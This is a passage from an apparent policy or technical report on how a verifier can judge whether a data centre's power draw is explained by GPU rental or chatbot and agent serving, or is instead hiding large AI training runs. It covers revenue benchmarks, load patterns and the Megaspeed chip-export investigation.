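This reply may well be true, but it describes serving a model rather than rendering. A video model produces a picture from a prompt without changing its weights, which makes the work serving, while a renderer calculates a picture from a scene that artists built. The chip industry also separates the two. Gupte's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* lists text-to-video generation and rendering as separate uses of the RTX PRO 6000, with a different speed-up for each.

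The operator of a video service should be able to identify the model and show the verifier its users' requests and the video it delivered. Scene files and render licences don't help in checking such a service. Visual-effects revenue no longer limits the possible load, which is much larger because anyone can order a video. The verifier also has a new reason to suspect training, because somebody had to train the video model and a company that sells its own model will probably want to train a better one.

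Real studios do some training too. Wētā trained a neural network on a selected set of examples to predict how characters' skin moves in *Fire and Ash*. Signs of training at a render farm therefore don't prove that the operator lied about making films. The verifier would need to find out how large the training job was, because a network for skin movement wouldn't occupy thousands of accelerators for months.

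## How much power GPU rental can explain

GPU rental can explain loads well above roughly 30 MW, the point beyond which there are too few film rendering customers, because the companies that train the largest AI models also rent GPUs. CoreWeave, a GPU rental company, alone had more than 1.7 GW running at the end of September 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

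But a rental claim also rules out much less, because tenants are free to train models. The operator is claiming only that it doesn't choose the work, so a verifier who accepts the claim still has to find out what the tenants are running. Some tenants are cloud companies with customers of their own, such as Microsoft, which uses CoreWeave's Helios site. The party that decides what a chip computes may therefore be several contracts away from the party that pays for the electricity.

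A rental claim can still be false. The operator may have no tenants and be training its own model, or its only tenant may be a sister company. Checking the operator's finances, customers and power readings can help expose a false claim.

### Clusters, hours and marketplaces

Most of CoreWeave's business is wholesale. A customer signs a contract for a large block of chips, often before they are installed, and CoreWeave borrows against such contracts to buy the hardware. In the third quarter of 2026, 98% of its revenue came from customers who had committed to buying capacity, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Its backlog of signed business was about $132.5 billion, or nine years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Some of its contracts are short-term. CoreWeave's managers said these helped raise its profit margin, but didn't say how much revenue they bring in.

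Hourly rental is for customers who want a few servers for an afternoon or a week without committing to more. It accounts for at most 2% of CoreWeave's revenue. The company ran about 1.6 GW on average that quarter, and 2% of that is 32 MW, spread over all its sites. The big cloud companies also rent by the hour and may do more of it, so 32 MW isn't a limit for the whole market. But an operator who claims to fill 100 MW with hourly customers is claiming about three times CoreWeave's maximum.

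GPU marketplaces deal mostly in small lots. About 90 H100 servers draw one megawatt, and that is a lot of spare machines for one owner. A marketplace's total load could be much larger, but it is spread across many electricity meters. Marketplace rental can explain 100 MW at one site only if one owner has listed nearly 9,000 servers there. The broker would then have listings and payment records for those servers, and the verifier could rent a few to check whether they exist.

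| Kind of rental | Evidence of size | What it can explain at one site |
|---|---|---|
| Whole clusters under contract | Anthropic took all 340 MW of Colossus 1, and uses Amazon's 1,037 MW site in Indiana | All four sizes, up to 1 GW |
| Hourly rental | At most about 32 MW across all CoreWeave sites | 1 MW easily, 10 MW plausibly |
| GPU marketplace | Many owners with small lots | 1 MW, or more if one owner is unusually large |

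### What a megawatt should earn

Dividing a rental company's revenue by the power it has in use gives a benchmark for other sites. The right figure for power is the average over the period, because a hall that opens in September earns almost nothing in the third quarter. CoreWeave had 1.5 GW active at the end of June 2026, according to The Energy Mag, and just over 1.7 GW at the end of September, so the average was about 1.6 GW:

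$3.661 billion × 4 ÷ 1,600 MW ≈ $9.2 million per MW per year

Contracted power would give a badly wrong answer. CoreWeave has 4.6 GW under contract, 2.7 times what it runs.

The same calculation for two other quarters gives similar results. The 2025 power figures come from CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

| Quarter | Revenue | Average active power | Revenue per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|
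| Q3 2025 | $1.365 billion | 530 MW | $10.3 million |
| Q2 2026 | $2.575 billion | 1,250 MW | $8.2 million |
| Q3 2026 | $3.661 billion | 1,600 MW | $9.2 million |

The figure for the second quarter of 2026 is probably low because the company was growing so fast. It added nearly 500 MW in those three months, and some of that may have come too late to earn much. Managers said prices then rose by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Revenue per megawatt rose by only 11%, presumably because most customers were still paying under older contracts. A new site that signed all its tenants in the autumn of 2026 could therefore earn well above the benchmark.

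These figures are lower than the $12.4 million per megawatt calculated from renting H100s at $2 an hour, but that calculation counted only power for computing equipment. If CoreWeave's active power includes cooling, the comparable figure is $12.4 million divided by Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.4, or $8.9 million, which is very close to these figures.

A 100 MW rental site should therefore take in roughly $0.8 to $1 billion a year, or about $2.5 million a day. A 10 MW site should take in $80 to $100 million. Sums like these leave traces in several places:

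- **Hardware.** At about $45,000 each, the 44,000 B300s that 100 MW can run would cost $2 billion. The company should own them, lease them or owe money on them.
- **Advance payments.** In the third quarter CoreWeave's balance of money received for services not yet delivered grew by $2.1 billion.
- **Contracts.** Hardly anyone buys $2 billion of chips without signed customers, and lenders will want to see the contracts.
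- **Electricity.** At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, a full year at 100 MW costs $53 million, about 6% of the expected revenue. A company that earns little more than its electricity bill isn't renting out modern AI chips at market prices.

Income tax is a limited check on a claimed GPU rental business, because a real neocloud may have no profit to tax. CoreWeave made a net loss of $709 million in the quarter, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, largely because its interest bill was $846 million. Sales taxes depend on invoices, not profits, so they are a better check where they apply, although many countries exempt services sold abroad. Customs declarations are better still for hardware that crosses a border.

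A moderate shortfall in rental revenue has many innocent causes. A site that earns half the benchmark may be new or partly empty, or its chips may be old. But if it earns a tenth of the benchmark, most of its chips have no paying tenant and should be idle. If power readings show that those chips are running hard, someone is using them without paying, most likely the operator.

The money test can't show what the tenants are doing, since a tenant pays the same rent to train a model as to serve one. It also fails if the owner pays itself rent through another company, so it matters who the customers are.

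### A few very large tenants

CoreWeave's largest customer provided 30% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its second largest provided 24%. A year earlier, a single customer had provided 67%. Nebius, another neocloud, got 33% of its revenue from its largest customer. A verifier who treated one dominant customer as a warning sign would therefore have flagged CoreWeave, which has a real business and audited accounts. Dependence on one customer is even stronger at individual sites, where one tenant may take the whole building, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1.

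These shares also give a rough idea of how much computing one tenant can control. If CoreWeave's customers use power in proportion to what they pay, the largest uses about 480 MW. Nine months of training on B300s at that power would total about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the expected size of the largest training runs of late 2026. CoreWeave has many older chips, and its sites are far apart, so this customer probably couldn't use all 480 MW for one run. Still, a single tenant of an ordinary rental company could be training a model close to the frontier.

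Public accounts rarely help identify a large GPU tenant. CoreWeave labels its large customers A, B, C and D in its filing, and the letters may refer to different companies from one period to the next. Customer A's fall from 67% of revenue to 24% therefore doesn't mean that any one company cut its spending. So it is normal for a published report not to name the tenant. It is much more suspicious if the operator won't give the name to a verifier in confidence, because an operator can hardly run a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars without knowing who the customer is.

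A related tenant, such as a company with the same owner, is harder to judge. The contract, invoices and bank transfers can be real even though the money never leaves the group, so they don't show that an outsider wanted the chips. The verifier should find out who owns the tenant and where it gets the money for the rent. Financial ties alone don't prove much, because neoclouds, their customers and their suppliers often finance one another. CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts that most of the capital the company needs in 2027 will come from customers' advance payments and hardware partners such as Nvidia, according to Wheatley.

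Slow payment is common too. The amount that customers owed CoreWeave grew by $1.74 billion in the quarter, equal to nearly half its revenue. But the company expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, so real customers do pay very large sums. A tenant that has used 100 MW for a year and paid nothing, in advance or in arrears, has received about $900 million of free computing, which an unrelated customer wouldn't normally get.

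### Full halls and empty ones

A rental company can rent out every GPU and still draw far less than its rated power, because tenants don't use everything they rent. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports the power of 756 Nvidia GPUs in a university cluster, recorded every second for 31 days. The chips used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at full rated power. Users' jobs accounted for 93% of that energy, so unassigned chips used little of it.

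During jobs that lasted at least two hours, the chips were working only 61% of the time. They had no program loaded for 24% of the time, and for the other 15% they had a program loaded but did almost nothing. One L40S, a graphics chip, drew about 110 watts while idle with a program loaded and only about 35 watts once the program had ended. Training jobs wasted 6% of their energy idling with a program loaded, and long-lived serving jobs wasted 48%.

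The results probably understate the load at a commercial site. University researchers run many short experiments and leave chips idle while they fix their code. Only 32 of the cluster's 756 GPUs were H100s or B200s. Lei and colleagues warn that the cluster's overall utilisation isn't meant to represent industry use. Epoch AI's estimate for the large sites it tracks, 60–80% of capacity, is a better guide to what a busy neocloud draws.

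The level of the load is more informative than its steadiness, because hundreds of small customers can together produce a fairly steady load. The H100 server at Brookhaven drew 18% of its rated power when idle and 78% while training a language model. At those rates, a hall with 100 MW of rated equipment draws about 18 MW if every chip is idle and 78 MW if every chip is training. If 500 equal tenants shared the hall, and each independently trained on all its chips half the time and left them idle otherwise, the total would average 48 MW. It would rarely differ from that by more than 3 MW, because the tenants' ups and downs would mostly cancel out. Real tenants keep similar working hours, so their load would vary more.

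A load that stays near 78 MW for months suggests one tenant, or very few, with enough work queued to keep every chip busy. That fits a contract for the whole cluster, and training particularly well, but not an operator's claim that hundreds of customers rent the chips by the hour.

A site that sits idle for a long time is not being used for training during that time, but the idleness itself needs explaining. Weak demand was not a convincing explanation in late 2026, when CoreWeave's managers said that even older chips cost 30–50% more to rent than in the previous quarter. The hall may be waiting for parts or a grid connection, or a tenant may have reserved the chips and be paying for them before it is ready to use them. The chips may also have been removed. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions an accusation that the Chinese developer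 DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips elsewhere. Missing chips and switched-off chips look the same on a meter, so an inspector has to go and count them.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Singapore and the United States are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, on suspicion that it helped Chinese customers get Nvidia chips that the United States doesn't allow them to buy. The main difficulty has been counting the chips. Investigators had records of a huge number of chips and needed to find the buildings that housed them, which is the opposite of the usual verification problem.

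Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company. It took its present name in 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, the company had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips. They need 190 to 310 MW, depending on the mix of models. Renting them out at CoreWeave's rates should bring in roughly $2 to $3 billion a year.

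The money seems to have come from a customer. Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne. In return, the companies pledged some of their assets to Apex. The same person said such prepayments were common in the industry, and CoreWeave's accounts support this. The rules at the time let Chinese companies rent chips located outside China. A dominant customer and a huge advance payment were therefore compatible with an honest business, though Alibaba decided what many of the chips did.

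The location of the chips was harder to explain. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes the American side of the investigation. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of Nvidia's direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Commerce agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore to check how it was using the chips and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over what became a criminal investigation.

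Singapore's police began their own inquiry in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). They wanted to find out whether servers that companies had declared as bound for Malaysia had later gone elsewhere. Declarations made in Singapore couldn't settle that, so the police sought records from the American server maker Supermicro and from the destination countries. The ministry says Supermicro gave limited cooperation and repeated requests to US authorities brought little help. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that the former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

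More than half of the imported chips belonged to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, but on its own visits to Megaspeed's data centres Nvidia saw only a few thousand of those, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Running the rest would have needed roughly another 90 to 150 MW. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware hadn't gone to China, but it declined to say whether the chips in storage made up the difference. Megaspeed had a reason to stockpile because a new US permit system was due to take effect in May 2025, and it bought most of its Nvidia processors in the six weeks before that. But leaving 100 MW of chips in boxes for a year would mean forgoing about $900 million in rent.

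Later reporting cast doubt on Nvidia's checks. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold through its partners was 50,000 too low. According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. The records don't establish who supplied the chips.

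Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The company's statement overstates how far the US inspection cleared it, since a criminal investigation followed. In November 2026 Megaspeed said that it ran a legitimate business and had hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to News Made Clear's *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024* (2026).

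On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, several related companies and Apex on its trade blacklist, citing a significant risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. AsiaOne reported that, as of 25 November, no authority had found that Megaspeed broke the export rules.

The blacklisting also revealed one of Megaspeed's leases. The data-centre landlord DayOne is ending its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which had rented 18 MW, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). Even if all of that power went to computing equipment, it could run only about 13,000 H100s or 8,000 B300s, less than a tenth of the chips that Megaspeed imported. The company had other landlords, so this doesn't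 show that any chips are missing. But adding up the power in all its leases, using records that Megaspeed doesn't control, would give the maximum number of chips it could have been running. Any chips above that number would have to be in storage or in someone else's building.

Neither government's statement covers what the chips were computing. If investigators find all the chips in Malaysia, Megaspeed can answer the smuggling allegation, but someone checking for large training runs will still need to ask Alibaba how it used the chips.

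## How much power chatbot and agent serving can explain

An operator that says its site answers users' requests is making a claim about what the chips compute, unlike one that says it rents them out. A verifier can therefore estimate how many requests the electricity would cover and ask where the users are. The number of users needed to explain the load depends heavily on the kind of request. A 100 MW site needs about as many users as ChatGPT has if it gives short chat answers, but only about a million if its users are software developers who work with AI agents all day.

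### How a request uses electricity

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chips first process the whole prompt at once, then produce the answer one token at a time, reading the model's weights from memory again for each new token. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that the energy per request rises roughly in line with the answer's length.

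A chip takes about as long to read a model's weights for fifty users as for one, so operators group requests into batches. An H100 can read about 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory. If a model has 33 billion weights of one byte each, the chip needs 10 milliseconds to read them, and a single user gets at most 100 tokens a second. A 400-token answer then takes four seconds and, at 1.4 kW, uses 1.6 watt-hours (Wh). If fifty users share each reading, the same answer uses about 0.03 Wh. Real services don't save quite that much, but estimates that ignore batching and similar techniques are 4 to 20 times too high, according to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*.

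Operators also keep spare servers running so that answers stay fast at busy hours. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, reports that idle machines account for only 10% of the energy of a typical text request at Google.

### The demand test

A site that draws 100 MW uses 2.4 billion Wh a day:

100 million W × 24 hours = 2.4 billion Wh

Published estimates for one chat request run from 0.24 to 3 Wh, so 100 MW could answer between 0.8 billion and 10 billion requests a day. The low figure is more reliable because Google measured it on its own servers, for the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot, while the 3 Wh comes from a 2023 estimate that relied on early analysts' assumptions. Bahi found that five separate estimates for standard chat services lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, and uses 0.34 Wh as the reference value for a short answer. At that rate, 100 MW covers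 7.1 billion answers a day.

A verifier who accepted the old figure of 3 Wh per request could miss most of a site's real activity. At that figure, an operator could explain a 100 MW load with 0.8 billion short requests a day. At 0.34 Wh per request, those requests need only 11 MW, so the other 89 MW is being used for something else.

ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, handled 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to PPC Land. If every reply had been a short text answer, the service would have needed about 35 MW. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with the head of ChatGPT's consumer product, gives 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026. Short answers to that many users would take 100 MW if each sent an average of about 41 messages a week. The average in July 2025 was at most 36, because ChatGPT already had more than 500 million weekly users by that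 March, according to Outlook Business. An average of 41 is believable, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the service more often over time.

Short chat answers can therefore explain a 100 MW load for ChatGPT and perhaps a few rivals, but not for a little-known chatbot. They can't explain a 1 GW load for anyone, because that would take 71 billion answers a day, more than eight for every person on Earth.

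Other requests need more energy. The table uses Bahi's reference values and ranges. A reasoning answer is one the model gives after producing a long stretch of working that the user may never see. A developer-day is one programmer's use of coding agents in a day.

| Request | Energy each | Number per day at 100 MW | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 7.1 billion | 2.4–15 billion |
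| Image | 1.2 Wh | 2 billion | 0.2–3.8 billion |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 510 million | 71 million–2.2 billion |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 19 million | 2.5–560 million |
| Task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 16 million | 8–40 million |
| Developer-day | 2,150 Wh | 1.1 million | 0.4–2 million |

If one answer in ten involves reasoning, the average energy per answer rises to 0.78 Wh, and 100 MW covers 3.1 billion answers a day instead of 7.1 billion. Image generation adds less to the load. According to ClawBeat, ChatGPT's users make 1.5 billion images a week, which takes about 11 MW at 1.2 Wh each.

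These figures also go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. A verifier who uses last year's figure will probably underestimate how many users are needed to explain a given power load.

### Why agents need far fewer users

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, changing code and running tests. At each step, the software sends the model a growing record of the work so far. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites measurements of GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, in which the median request had 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens. A typical chat request has about 1,000 input tokens or fewer and about 100 output tokens.

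The server doesn't have to process all 68,000 tokens afresh. It had kept its earlier results for about 63,000 of them (this is called caching), so only 5,000 were new. Bahi's database includes energy figures per token from Simon Couch, an analyst who worked them out for a coding agent. Applied to the Copilot request, they give:

new input: 5,000 tokens × 390 Wh per million = 1.95 Wh

cached input: 63,000 tokens × 39 Wh per million = 2.46 Wh

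output: 247 tokens × 1,950 Wh per million = 0.48 Wh

The request uses 4.9 Wh in total, about 14 times as much as a short chat answer. It would use 27 Wh without caching. A 150 Wh task corresponds to about 30 of these requests with caching, which is a plausible number of steps for an agent.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. The values for agent tasks and developer-days come from the logs of two people, Couch and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who may well be heavier users than most. No provider publishes how much energy cached input uses. Hausfather tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy used for new input, which would put the Copilot request between 2.7 and 8.6 Wh. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 Wh for a single GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 tokens of input, 1,500 of output and a lot of reasoning. Couch's figures would give about 7 Wh for those tokens, a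 fifth as much.

Even so, coding agents greatly reduce the number of users needed to explain a large load. An operator serving short chat answers needs about 1.2 billion weekly users to fill 100 MW, while one serving coding agents needs roughly 1.1 million developers a day, or between 0.4 and 2 million on the published range. At 1 GW, the coding-agent operator needs about 11 million developers a day. A little-known company could have a million developers as customers, so fame is no longer a useful guide to whether an operator has enough users to explain its load.

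The number of users needed to explain a given power load should rise again as serving takes less computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of computing therefore does about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Because one agent request can take as much energy as a dozen chats, a verifier should ask for token counts as well as user and request counts. Providers that charge by the token already count them, and usually list new input, cached input and output separately. If an operator claims to use 100 MW to serve requests like Copilot's, its log should contain about 490 million of them a day.

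### How common honest serving is

Leading AI companies use less of their computing to serve customers than their public image suggests. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI's figures for 2025 are $4.1 billion for research and development and about $2.7 billion for serving, or 40% of the total.

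*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The runs that produced the released models accounted for 10% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models. If Anthropic resembles these companies, final training runs take roughly 7–15% of its total computing. These are shares of spending, so the shares of electricity may differ somewhat.

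Serving is more common elsewhere. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts it at about two thirds of all AI computing, up from one third in 2023, and reports CoreWeave's confirmation that more than half of its chips now serve models. Activant is an investor and explains little about the two-thirds figure, but the figure doesn't conflict with Anthropic's accounts. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Other companies have less reason to do frontier research and more reason to run existing models.

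Chatbot and agent serving is therefore an ordinary explanation for a 100 MW load. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. Even if all of them were as efficient as B300s, they would need more than 14 GW. If a third of that power went to serving, it would account for nearly fifty 100 MW sites.

Few companies could use 1 GW for serving. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW in total and Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. Serving takes a third of Anthropic's total, or less than 0.5 GW. Some forecasters expect each company to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, enough for up to 2 GW of serving at Anthropic's ratio, though spread over many sites. Google and Meta could also use 1 GW for serving. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which includes serving Gemini to companies. In mid-2025, about half of Meta's went to choosing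 posts and advertisements for its users. That work is mostly unrelated to chatbots, but it still counts as serving because it runs finished models.

An operator that claims a gigawatt of serving at one site should therefore be one of these companies or have one as a tenant. All of them also train models, so knowing which company uses a site isn't enough to tell whether the site is used for serving. A company's overall split between training and serving is a poor guide to any one building, since it can train in one and serve from another.

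### Nights, weekends and outages

A service that answers people should be less busy when they sleep. Maksimov writes that demand from serving rises in peak hours and falls when fewer people are using the service. A verifier can see this daily cycle in the hourly readings that utilities already have, but can't see the training cadence in them.

Operators don't have to report how their load varies, so the depth of the cycle has to be estimated. Take a hall with 100 MW of rated equipment. At the rates measured at Brookhaven, it draws 18 MW when every chip is idle and about 78 MW when every chip is busy. Suppose that the chips are busy 90% of the time at the afternoon peak and 30% of the time in the middle of the night. Then:

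afternoon: 18 + 0.9 × 60 = 72 MW

night: 18 + 0.3 × 60 = 36 MW

Requests fall by two thirds but power only halves, because idle servers still use electricity. Chips that keep a model loaded while they wait draw more power than fully idle ones, which would make the dip even smaller. If the operator moved the night's requests onto a third of its servers and switched the others off, the load would drop to about 26 MW or less.

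Several honest practices can flatten this cycle:

- **Users in many time zones.** Of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts in 2025, only about 330 million came from the United States, according to Outlook Business. If American requests fell by two thirds overnight and nothing else changed, the total would drop by just 9%. Some cycle should remain, because much of the other traffic comes from India, Europe and Africa, whose nights overlap.
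- **Cheaper jobs that can wait.** Some providers charge less for requests that they may answer within a day. They can fill the quiet hours with this work.
- **Company agents.** An agent can keep working after the person who started it has gone home. A service for office staff should still be quieter at weekends, unless its customers schedule their agents to run then.

A flat load doesn't disprove an operator's claim that it is serving chatbots or agents. But an operator that serves one country and whose load never dips has to explain what the site runs at night, and should have records of it. If requests halve at 3 a.m. while power stays level, the site is either switching to discounted jobs that customers ordered or doing other work, such as research or training.

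The verifier can also compare the load with events that the operator doesn't control. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, a newsletter article, mentions five major outages at Anthropic in March 2026. When a service stops receiving requests, its chips should fall towards idle within minutes. A site that supposedly runs only that service but stays at full power throughout a worldwide outage is probably doing something else. The verifier should first find out what failed, because some outages affect only one product or one group of servers.

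Product launches are less reliable evidence. After OpenAI released a popular image generator in March 2025, ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour, and the company borrowed computing capacity from its research division to meet demand. Chips that switch from research to serving may draw about as much power as before, so a full site can serve a surge of users without raising its load.

### Chips that only serve

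Most accelerators can both train and serve models, but some companies make chips only for serving. Amazon makes Inferentia, and the American company Groq makes chips that store a model's weights in small, very fast memory on the chip.

Such chips are poorly suited to training, partly because training needs much more memory than serving. Serving a model takes one or two bytes per weight, plus space for users' conversations. The usual training method takes about 16 bytes per weight, because it also stores the correction to each weight and a running average of earlier corrections. A model with 100 billion weights therefore takes 100–200 gigabytes to serve and about 1,600 gigabytes to train, not counting the intermediate results that training must store. Serving chips may also lack the fast links between racks that a large training run needs, and their makers often supply no training software.

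If an inspector finds only chips that are poorly suited to changing a model's weights, the claim that the site serves chatbots or agents is very strong, even without load curves or customer lists. The site could still generate text for someone else's training run.

A hall full of B300s is equally consistent with serving and training. If a site has both B300s and serving-only chips, the verifier can exclude the serving-only chips when calculating how much training the site could do. At a 100 MW site with 80 MW of serving-only chips and 20 MW of B300s, the B300s could still complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four and a half months. At a gigawatt site, serving-only chips would have to make up about 99% of the load before the remaining chips were too few to finish such a run in nine months.

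Before putting a chip in the serving-only group, the verifier should check its memory, its links to other chips and whether anyone has trained a large model on it. The chip's name or advertising isn't enough. Amazon's Trainium chips, for example, are used for both training and serving, despite their name.

### Users, traffic and money

A lack of users is the simplest evidence against a claim that chatbot serving explains a large load. A chat service that used 100 MW would be among the most popular in the world, and outsiders would know about it from app-store rankings, website statistics and their own phones. A service for companies can be less visible, but a verifier can contact its customers. Anthropic, for example, had more than 11,900 customers that each generated at least $100,000 in revenue, according to Sacra. The verifier can also send requests to the service, then ask the operator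 to find them in the site's log.

Internet traffic is a limited test for chatbot serving because text takes up little data. If each of 7.1 billion daily answers has 400 tokens of about four bytes, they total 11 terabytes a day, or roughly one gigabit a second. A good home fibre connection can carry this, although sending each answer in many small pieces adds to the total. Agents produce even less text for the same electricity but may take in far more. If the software resends the full record of the work at every step, 490 million requests a day with 68,000 tokens each come to about 130 terabytes of input.

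Traffic volume should therefore concern a verifier only if it is close to zero. The number of separate requests is more informative. A site that answers 7.1 billion requests a day receives about 82,000 every second, from many addresses. A few long-lasting connections to the operator's own offices would not fit a public chatbot, though they could fit a service that sends its users' requests through another data centre first.

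An operator that says its customers pay will find it harder to explain missing revenue. Renting 100 MW of AI chips costs roughly $0.9 billion a year at CoreWeave's rates, and a serving business normally hopes to earn more than its computing costs. In 2025 Anthropic earned about $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing for customers. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If less than a third of the computing bill went to serving, each dollar spent on serving brought in more than $5.40. At those two ratios, 100 MW of paid serving should earn about $1.5 billion to $5 billion a year.

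The range is wide because prices and costs are changing fast. Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue fell from 2.08 times its total computing bill in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 times in the third, mainly because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. A new company may also sell below cost to attract users, in which case its investors' money should appear in the accounts instead. A free chatbot may earn almost nothing. Both of these cases require users, so neither can explain a billion dollars of computing at an operator that reports no revenue and no users.

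### An operator that serves only itself

Most of these tests assume outside customers. An operator could answer that its own staff and their agents use the whole site. If so, having no app, no sales and little outside traffic would not count against the operator, and neither would agents running all night.

The size of the workforce gives a first check. If a company had 10,000 developers, each using as much energy as the two analysts in Bahi's database, they would need 21.5 MWh a day, which is a constant load of 0.9 MW. To fill 100 MW, each developer would have to use about 110 times as much, or 10 kW around the clock, which is enough to run seven H100s.

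This would be hard to believe of an ordinary company in 2026, but it is easier to believe of an AI developer, where one researcher can set hundreds of agents to work. A limit based on headcount could therefore be out of date soon after a verifier sets it.

Checking what the agents produced is a better test. Agents that use $0.9 billion of computing a year should leave code changes, test results, reports and an approved budget. The operator should also be able to name the models it runs and let the verifier check their weights and re-run a random sample of requests. If the content is secret, the verifier should do this on a computer that both sides trust.

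If an operator refuses all of this, the verifier has to take its word for 100 MW of private computing. The claim may be true, but a company secretly training a model could make it more easily than any other serving claim, because it needs no customers to confirm it. The agents' output needs particular attention if the company also develops models, because it may be training its next model on that output.

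## When running a model is part of training one

A claim that a power load comes from serving chatbots reassures a verifier only if serving is separate from training and can't by itself make a model more dangerous. Neither is certain. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that rules based on the size of training runs would become less effective if developers used much more computing for each request, since a model that works longer on a problem can get better results. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration, that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts.

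Ord also points out that developers run models inside the lab as part of training. This matters more for checking a declared use, because chips doing this work run the same software as chips serving a chatbot's users.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by practising. Each round has four steps:

1. The model receives a batch of tasks, such as maths problems, and writes several attempts at each.
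2. Software scores the attempts, for instance by checking the final answer or running the code.
3. The training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.
4. The new weights go to the chips that write the attempts.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind on a model with 32 billion weights. In each round the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, and the training program then updated the weights eight times.

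Writing attempts is the same computation as serving, and in most published measurements it takes up most of the time in each training round. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier figures of about 70%, 85% and over 90%, and measured 49% and 58% themselves. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a model with 7 billion weights.

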